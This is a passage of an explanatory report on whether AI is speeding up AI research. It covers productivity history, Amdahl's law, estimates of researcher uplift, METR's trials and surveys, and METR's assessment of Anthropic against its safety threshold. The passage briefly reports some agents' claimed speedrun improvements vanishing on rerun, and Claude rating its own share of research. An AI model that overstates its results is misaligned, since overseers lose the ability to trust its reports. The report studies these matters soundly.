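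The best-known explanation is that firms needed decades to reorganize. The economic historian Paul David made this argument in 1990 by comparing computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) recounts how older factories carried power from a steam engine to their machines through a system of belts. Replacing the belts with wires and electric motors saved energy. Owners made a further gain by redesigning their factories, since they no longer had to arrange the machines around a central source of power. The redesign took much longer than buying a motor because it required new layouts and new ways of working.

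The dates fit this account fairly well. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*, productivity grew less than 1.5% a year in the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. The growth rate then doubled for the ten years from 1915. Computers were also followed by about 25 years of slow growth and then a decade of fast growth. But two or three episodes are a small sample, and the pattern is a poor guide to what comes next. In *Will history repeat itself?*, the economist Chad Syverson pointed out that electrification brought a second acceleration after a pause. Computers did not bring a similar acceleration in the 2010s.

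### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed the reorganization argument into a theory of mismeasurement called the productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm's staff spend a tenth of their time for two years redesigning how the firm works around its new computers. During those years, its measured productivity is about 10% lower than it would otherwise be, because the accounts don't count the redesign as output. When the new methods start to raise sales, the accounts record no increase in inputs, so measured productivity growth is too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson conclude that optimism about a technology and disappointment with recent statistics can both be justified.

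Hidden investment can explain the Solow paradox only if it was large in the 1970s and 1980s. Oliner and colleagues estimated such investment and added it to the accounts, which made the acceleration of 1995–2000 larger and the growth after 2000 weaker. That fits a J-curve that dips in the late 1990s, when firms were investing most heavily, and rises after 2000. It does little to explain the slow decades before 1995, because a correction that raised growth in those decades would have made the later acceleration smaller.

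Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, offered a more extreme version. He assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm's work, and estimated that computers had reduced output growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel objected that this disruption would largely disappear once the investment boom ended, whereas firms keep paying for training, support and upkeep as long as they use computers.

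The shortage of computers is the best supported of these explanations for the years before 1995, because it does not rely on unmeasured quantities and its arithmetic also fits the revival. Slow reorganization probably mattered too, but it is much harder to measure.

### How well the comparison fits AI labs

The computer industry is strong evidence that very fast progress in a small industry can fail to show up in national productivity figures. Computer makers sold their machines, so anyone could follow the industry's progress by comparing prices and specifications. Progress at an AI lab that keeps its best model to itself would be harder to see.

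The same history also weighs against expecting fast progress in one industry to transform the economy soon afterwards. According to Byrne and colleagues' figures, making and using IT raised US output per hour by about 40% over the 38 years to 2012. That is a large gain, but far from an industrial revolution within a few years. Productivity growth sped up after 1995, and by 2004 output per hour was about 14% higher than it would have been on the earlier trend, but only about half of that extra output came from IT. People who expect slow adoption can reasonably cite this as the usual pattern.

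Those who expect AI to automate research before it brings broad economic gains reply that computers did not do their own research, since engineers still designed each new generation. Baily and colleagues distinguish three kinds of technology. Some, like the light bulb, raise productivity once. Others, like the dynamo, lead to many further inventions, and others, like the microscope, make research itself more efficient. They think generative AI resembles both the dynamo and the microscope, though they expect firms to take a long time to absorb it.

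Computers were also a research tool for improving computers, and Nordhaus's series gives a rough idea of how much that helped. Computation became about 400,000 times cheaper between 1945 and 1980, yet the annual rate of improvement after 1980 was only about 1.7 times the earlier rate. The size of the industry and the difficulty of further improvements also changed, among other things, so the comparison is weak evidence about cause. But it fits the weak-link argument, since progress did not speed up very much when computation became almost free but people still had to do the rest of the research. AI could speed up progress more by taking over the engineers' work as well, though labs would still have to wait for their experiments to run.

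## How faster coding translates into faster AI progress

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Such a gain usually shrinks at each step from faster coding to faster AI progress. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, and research also needs chips to run experiments. Some of the growth in AI capability also comes from bigger training runs instead of better methods.

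Two measures of coding are easy to confuse with researcher uplift, which counts the value of all of a researcher's work. *Coding uplift* is how many times more code a person writes per hour of coding with AI than without it. *Code output* is how many times more code a person produces per day, which also depends on how much of the day they spend coding. Two other multipliers measure the resulting AI progress. A software progress multiplier covers only better methods, while an overall progress multiplier also counts growth in training compute.

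### What researcher uplift means

Researcher uplift is the hardest of these to define precisely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt defines it as "serial labor acceleration". A company has an uplift of 4 if it would be equally happy keeping its AI or giving it up for staff who do everything four times as fast, including thinking, writing and meetings. Having four times as many staff would help less, because people have to divide up the work and wait for each other's results.

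Asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI can overstate the uplift. Suppose a researcher spends four days on ordinary research and one day using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken ten days by hand. The same work would have taken 14 days without AI instead of five, an apparent speed-up of 2.8. But without AI the researcher would never have built the dashboard. If it is worth no more than a day of ordinary research, the true uplift is at most 1. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay argued more generally that such measures ignore how AI changes which work a company does. For a similar reason, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about value to the respondent's team or its leadership in its survey of AI use.

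Forecasts depend on the definition. In a staff survey that Anthropic ran in March 2026, the median answer was a fourfold uplift, but the company did not publish the question. Greenblatt guessed about 1.55. He wrote that a true uplift of 4 would have cut the median wait for an Automated Coder from four years to about 1.3 years.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument about parallel processors in 1967, and it is now known as Amdahl's law:

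speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not sped up + share sped up ÷ its speed-up)

Suppose a research project takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the coding takes 2.5 hours and the project takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. Even if coding took no time, the other work would still take 20 hours, so faster coding alone can't more than double the project's speed. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* found large speed-ups on some tasks and much smaller ones on others in the same group of occupations, and noted that the tasks with smaller speed-ups may become bottlenecks.

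Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks. If that were strictly true of AI research, twice as many projects would mean twice as much code, and Anthropic's code output could have risen at most twofold. It rose eightfold, so either researchers have changed how they work, for example by testing more ideas in code instead of thinking them through first, or much of the extra code is unnecessary.

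### Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who worked on the time horizon measure, used the eightfold figure in July 2026 to estimate researcher uplift at Anthropic. He presented the result as a personal view with which some METR colleagues disagree. The simplest version assumes that code and other work combine as cooks and ovens did in the pizzeria example at an elasticity of one. It also assumes that AI does not help with anything except code. Then

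researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

With half of research time spent coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Nobody knows the elasticity between code and other research work, but its value hardly affects the result. The table gives Kwa's figures for an eightfold increase in code, assuming researchers divide their time most productively.

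| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding uplift needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When the elasticity is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers spend less time coding. Producing eight times the code would then have required AI to make coding extremely fast, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. When the elasticity is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller coding uplift explains the same eightfold increase. The less useful extra code is, the faster people must have been writing it, and these two effects offset each other.

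This is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly only when code output has risen about 7.4-fold (e squared). With a 20-fold rise, elasticities of 0.5 and 2 would give uplifts of 3.4 and 6.0, so the method will become less reliable as code output grows.

Kwa's estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If that share were 30% instead of 50%, the uplift would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median answer when people were asked what was reasonable, which is weak evidence for such an important assumption.

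### Why the uplift could be below 2

At a coding share of one half, the uplift falls below 2 if the real increase in code is less than fourfold. Anthropic's increase was eightfold, but verbose code could account for much of the difference. In a METR experiment in early 2025, ten programmers wrote an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines on tasks for which they could use AI. Dividing by the central estimate of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's increase to about 4.4-fold.

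Kwa doubts that verbosity explains more than about half of the increase. Anthropic's code output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code. It has more than tripled since, but the newer models do not seem much wordier than earlier ones. The argument is reasonable, though Kwa adds that researchers who no longer have time to read their code may let it become bloated.

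Researchers may also write code that hardly matters. At METR, people have used AI to draw diagrams of how a project's tasks depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Such code is probably worth something, since people choose to spend time on it. But if AI lets them write it 25 times as fast, it can be worth writing at a twenty-fifth of the value that would justify writing it by hand. People may also produce more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun.

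Nate Rush, who commented on a draft, gave these problems more weight. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is about 2.5-fold, which implies a 1.6-fold uplift. Rush still found a twofold uplift plausible and objected mainly to drawing such a strong conclusion from a single metric.

Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up low-stakes coding far more than coding where mistakes have serious consequences. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, the eightfold increase implies that low-stakes coding became 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding only 2.8 times. Researcher uplift is then about 2.5, with a range of 2.3 to 2.7 across the divisions Kwa considers plausible. Adding the verbosity correction reduces the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

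The assumption that AI helps only with code, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If AI made the rest of a researcher's work just 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks the uplift is probably above 2. Anthropic itself warns that eightfold almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, so 2.5 is plausible but could easily be 50% too high.

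### From researchers to software

Researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips.

Greenblatt's rough formula for this step is

software progress multiplier = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in experiment compute)^0.45

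Each exponent is the percentage by which progress speeds up when its input rises by 1%. The exponents add up to one, so researchers who are four times as fast and have four times the chips make progress four times as fast. With the same chips, Kwa's uplift of 2.83 makes research only 2.83^0.55, or 1.77, times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would take an uplift of about 3.5.

The exponents are judgment calls, and Greenblatt considers a labor exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. An uplift of 2.83 gives a multiplier of 1.4 at 0.3 and 2.1 at 0.7. The formula also assumes an elasticity of one between labor and compute, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

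### From software to overall capability

A lab can raise effective compute both by buying chips and by improving its software. Suppose a lab doubles its training compute and quadruples its software efficiency each year. Effective compute then doubles three times a year, once because of chips and twice because of software. If software progress becomes twice as fast while chip purchases continue as before, effective compute doubles five times a year, so overall capability progresses only 1.67 times as fast as it did before.

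In this example, software accounts for two-thirds of the original progress, which is also Greenblatt's estimate for AI. The general formula is

overall multiplier = (software's share × software progress multiplier) + training compute's share

A software multiplier of 1.77 therefore speeds up overall progress by a factor of about 1.5. If software accounts for only half of progress, as *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes, the factor is 1.4. Greenblatt's guess of 1.55 for researcher uplift gives 1.2, which is within the 1.15 to 1.3 speed-up that, according to Mowshowitz, he expected for 2026.

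Kwa left out this last step. He compared the 1.77 with the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for dramatically faster progress, and concluded that the company would reach it at an uplift of about 3.5. But the threshold is a doubling of the pace of overall progress. By Greenblatt's numbers, software would have to progress 2.5 times as fast to meet it, which takes an uplift of 5.3. Greenblatt reports that the AI Futures Project's model gives a required uplift of around 8.

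### Cotra's calculation in reverse

Researchers can also work backward from a measured change in progress to the uplift that could explain it. Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) starts from METR's finding, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

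If overall progress doubled only because of better software, software must be progressing more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Cotra gives labor and experiment compute equal weight, so the software multiplier is the square root of researcher uplift. A multiplier of 2 to 3 therefore implies an uplift of 4 to 9.

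Diminishing returns raise the requirement further, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and faster progress uses them up sooner. Hiring and growth in compute offset this at the old pace, but the human workforce is not growing any faster now. AI therefore has to help more and more just to keep progress at its new speed.

Suppose that a software multiplier of 2.5 requires an uplift of 6.25 at first. Some months later, software efficiency is one doubling ahead of its old trend, and each further improvement takes 25% more research. Because research output grows only with the square root of labor, keeping the multiplier at 2.5 now requires 1.25², or about 1.6, times as much uplift, which brings it to nearly 10. Cotra's estimate for late 2026 is also about 10, with wide uncertainty. An uplift of 10 means that researchers get as much done as if they had ten days for each day that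 passes outside the office. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

### Reconciling the estimates

The figures of 3.5 and 10 conflict much less when both refer to the same target. The table shows the researcher uplift needed to double the pace of progress if experiment compute stays on its old trend, before accounting for diminishing returns.

| Exponent on labor | To double software progress | To double overall progress, if software was two-thirds of it | To double overall progress, if software was half of it |
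|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

Kwa's 3.5 is the uplift needed to double software progress, while Cotra's 4 to 9 mostly refers to doubling overall progress. That difference matters more than the small one between their exponents. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a much higher uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it then observed. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this estimate. An exponent of 0.3 and a software share of one half, the least favorable combination in the table, would produce it.

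The uplift that Cotra infers is still higher than the roughly 2.5 that Kwa estimated from code. Part of the difference may be real growth, since Kwa's code data end in the second quarter and METR's assessment runs to October. Kwa's figure also leaves out help with work other than coding. METR's twofold estimate is itself uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3. Under Greenblatt's formulas, an uplift of 2.5 makes overall progress about 1.4 times as fast, which is within that range.

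Extra chips could also close the gap. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab has good reason to give faster researchers more compute, because they can make use of more experiments. If experiment compute also rose to 2.5 times its old trend, an uplift of 2.5 would make software progress 2.5 times as fast and double the pace of overall progress. But the researchers' greater speed alone would then explain only about 44% of the increase in overall pace. Tadepalli likewise puts AI's share of the acceleration below half, whereas METR puts it at about 80%.

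### Which assumption matters most

Under the basic assumptions, the eightfold increase in code gives an overall progress multiplier of 1.51. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time. The range for the share of time spent coding is only illustrative.

| Assumption | Range | Overall progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between code and other work | 0.5 to 2 | 1.50 to 1.53 |
| Software's share of earlier progress | one half to two-thirds | 1.39 to 1.51 |
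| Real increase in code output | 2.5 to 8 times | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Exponent on labor | 0.3 to 0.7 | 1.24 to 1.71 |
| Share of research time spent coding before AI | 30% to 70% | 1.27 to 1.82 |

The share of time spent coding and the exponent on labor matter most here. A lab could determine the coding share fairly easily from old calendars, surveys or records of computer use. The backward calculation doesn't use that share, and its result depends mostly on the exponent. Lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.3 multiplies the uplift needed to double overall progress by about six if software accounted for two-thirds of progress, and by about eight if it accounted for half.

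The exponent also matters more as AI improves, because it applies to a larger productivity multiplier. If AI made a lab's researchers ten times as productive and the lab had the same chips, software progress would be twice as fast with an exponent of 0.3 and five times as fast with an exponent of 0.7.

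## What measurements inside labs have found

In late 2024, four researchers' estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research fell between 1.1 and 1.2 times. In November 2026, METR concluded from Anthropic's internal data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Most measurements from the years in between cover things such as working hours, lines of code or people's own impressions rather than research progress.

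### Two trials with programmers

The best-controlled evidence, which is also the oldest, comes from a randomized trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. According to METR (2026), tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points on average.

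The tools in that trial were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest. The 40-point error still matters because many later estimates rely on what people report about their own work. METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and actual gains for the same people on the same measure.

In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference.

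METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks by hand. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

A few such tasks can greatly change the result. A developer might have eight tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI would cut the total from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer kept the last two tasks out of the trial, METR would record a saving of only 10%.

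METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part, and developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any one task had taken. METR therefore calls the results very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up. These problems get worse as AI helps more, so a trial of this design would probably be even harder to run inside a frontier lab.

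### What people report about their own work

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers. The median respondent reported doing tasks three times as fast with AI. METR also used three questions to measure how much more valuable respondents thought their work had become. One asked how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

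On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times in March 2025 and 2 times in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's trial had found that AI slowed participants down in early 2025. This difference is what one would expect if people still overestimated AI's help, but the two groups did different work, so the results do not directly contradict each other. METR staff, who know about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group.

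METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may also over-represent enthusiasts.

In March 2026, Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain in output with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model. The figure was the median of 130 answers. Anthropic says the estimate covers the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, which should exclude some of the easy extra work that inflates such figures. The company still expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. An estimate of output is closer to METR's question about speed than to its questions about value, and fourfold is not far above the threefold median for speed.

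METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company cited in its February 2026 risk report, provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

By November 2026, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a gain of about 12 times from internal models, according to Cotra. The gain had plausibly grown since March, but the trial is a good reason to distrust the number.

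### What the labs count

Counts of lines of code don't depend on anyone's impressions, but they can rise without much benefit to research. Claude was behind the eightfold rise at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026, and wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May. According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae (2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

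The 45-fold figure is better evidence that people had stopped writing code themselves than that research had sped up as much as coding. If it had, Anthropic's researchers would have become more than five times as productive in a single quarter, and no other evidence suggests a jump of that size.

Anthropic has also tested whether Claude makes good research decisions. It collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each answer with the researcher's choice. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. Newer models therefore chose better than older ones, according to Claude's judgments. The test does not show that Claude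 has better judgment than researchers, because the researcher had gone wrong in every case.

In another experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The problem also had a clear score, which many research problems lack.

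In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the share of AI research that AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other internal documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated AI's role on Epoch AI's six-level scale, from no involvement to full autonomy.

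In August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI did most of the task from high-level instructions while a person supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads research at Anthropic by mid-2027 and comes close to full automation by the end of that year. A few months of a model's ratings of its own work are weak evidence for that forecast. Research also may not speed up in proportion to the share of tasks Claude leads, because the tasks that people still lead may be the slow ones.

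OpenAI reported that in September 2026 its research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures how long agents run, not what they discover. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach raises the figure as much as one that spends the night finding a better training method. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics, and its agents still needed frequent help from people.

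OpenAI released new measurements on November 18 under the title "The jagged frontier". According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models). Some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of agent computing a day. OpenAI evidently values this work highly, but the spending does not measure how much faster its research is going.

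### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR took a more direct approach in its November 2026 assessment. It first asked how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and then how much of any acceleration was due to AI, rather than asking how much work AI was doing.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's assessment of Anthropic, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic invited METR and gave it free use of its models, but did not pay it. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data.

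The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the company's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Including unreleased models raises the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. METR could date these models by when most Anthropic employees got access. The internal models also don't fit the explanation that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same, which Mowshowitz notes someone could argue from the public models alone.

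Other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged the overall figure to be about 2, but would not be surprised if the true value were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. The last column of the table applies that share to each estimate. For example, if progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would account for a multiplier of about 1.7. All the figures refer to overall capability, not just software.

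| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Pace with AI's share of the increase alone |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's models, lowest and highest alternative | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's overall judgment | 2 | 1.8 |

The 80% figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR calls the figure a guess and thinks factors other than AI influenced the first part of the acceleration, in late 2025.

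If the central estimates are roughly right, the speed-up came well before AI could do research alone. METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers at Anthropic described early signs that it soon might. People still do essential parts of the research, and a strict version of the weak-link argument would predict that this keeps the gains from AI close to zero. The estimated gains are larger than that, which supports the labs-first view on this important point.

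Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster. That reason is credible, since such details are valuable to competitors, but the redactions also hide METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

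The hidden evidence may not be decisive either. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's team also had some internal disagreements. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions.

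### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR saw Anthropic's records and confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, although larger training runs do produce better models. Buying more chips could still have contributed by providing more compute for experiments. Tadepalli thinks this explains much of the acceleration, and METR's published evidence is not enough to settle the disagreement.

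Another possibility is a temporary boost from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that uses practice tasks. A lab that spends little on this stage can increase that spending quickly, but only until it takes up a large part of the budget. Early in 2026, when time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* used this argument to predict that progress would slow down again in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure is also about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then. Such a boost could still explain part of the acceleration in late 2025, which METR itself suspects had causes other than AI.

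Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. A lab that starts a year behind and catches up within a year makes two years of progress in that time, even if the industry's best models are improving no faster than before. The figure for all developers is therefore important, and at 1.4 it suggests that the industry as a whole sped up less than Anthropic did.

METR suggests two other explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would exaggerate their improvement since. Or rival developers may have tuned their models more closely to the benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to real progress and the 1.4 may be too low. The public evidence doesn't clearly favor either explanation. Until it does, it would be a mistake to apply one company's 1.9 estimate to the whole industry.

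The benchmarks are a further limitation. Anthropic's models are getting close to the maximum score on many of them, which makes further progress harder to measure. The tasks also have clear instructions and can be graded by a program or a language model, so progress on messier work might not have sped up as much. This matters less for the labs-first view than for a forecast about office work, because much of AI research, though not the choice of what to research, also has clear scores.

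### What outsiders can check

Whether METR's public time horizons confirm the doubling of the pace depends heavily on the earlier period used for comparison. The doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, which makes the latest pace 1.9 times as fast. Compared with the 131-day doubling time that METR reported in January 2026, it is only 1.2 times as fast. Part of the acceleration clearly began before AI could do much research.

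Epoch AI's public index leads to a similar conclusion. In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the index's best score had been rising almost twice as fast since about April 2024 as in the two years before. AI systems were of little use as researchers in early 2024, so something else must have caused most of the speedup, most likely the new emphasis on training models to reason step by step. Progress can therefore nearly double in pace without much help from AI. However, METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's latest acceleration comes on top of the one Epoch AI found.

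METR has also directly tested how well agents do research on their own. In July 2026, it proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas, while people keep making progress. An agent with an expenditure horizon of $3,000 achieves more than people on any budget below that amount, and less on any budget above it.

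For the test, METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The contest resembles frontier research more than its size suggests, because labs have widely adopted a training method invented for it. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and estimated that each further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of human work and costs roughly $2,500.

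METR then spent more than $10,000 running six agents, which started from a record of 85.56 seconds. The agents' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,000. When humans do the work, $3,000 buys an improvement of about 1.2%, or one second. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their improvements vanished when METR reran their programs. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, although METR thought the contest's maintainer would accept only about 70% of the best models' changes.

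These gains are small compared with what people have spent on the contest, and METR concluded that agents working alone were not dramatically speeding up progress on it. That is compatible with a doubling at Anthropic, where researchers choose the direction and let agents do much of the work. METR also tested models from before the autumn of 2026, on a program that people had already improved many times. Its setup was probably inefficient, since experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but METR doubts that a better setup would have changed the horizons much.

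### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall capabilities progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the acceleration comes from AI automating research, not from compute or other inputs.

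According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's position in its August 2026 risk report was that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

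In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, based on METR's findings and the policy's wording. Others are less sure that AI is the cause. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, progress at twice the old pace would be only partly the kind the threshold describes. METR's result was well above the speed-up Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

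The wording favors Cotra. Anthropic only has to expect progress to double, not prove that it has, and AI only has to be a plausible cause. METR's central estimate is already about two, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. On that evidence, Anthropic has probably met its threshold. It would not meet a stricter test that required AI alone to have doubled the pace, because 80% of METR's estimated increase amounts to a multiplier of only 1.8.

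## What hiring and pay at AI labs reveal

Skeptics sometimes cite the labs' payrolls, arguing that if AI were automating AI research, labs would need fewer researchers and would not compete so hard for them. Pay is better evidence than staff surveys in one respect, because a lab loses money if it overestimates what its researchers are worth.

### How fast the labs are hiring

The best figures come from Anthropic, which disclosed them to sell shares to the public. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). In 2023, it had grown from 85 to 300 employees, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*.

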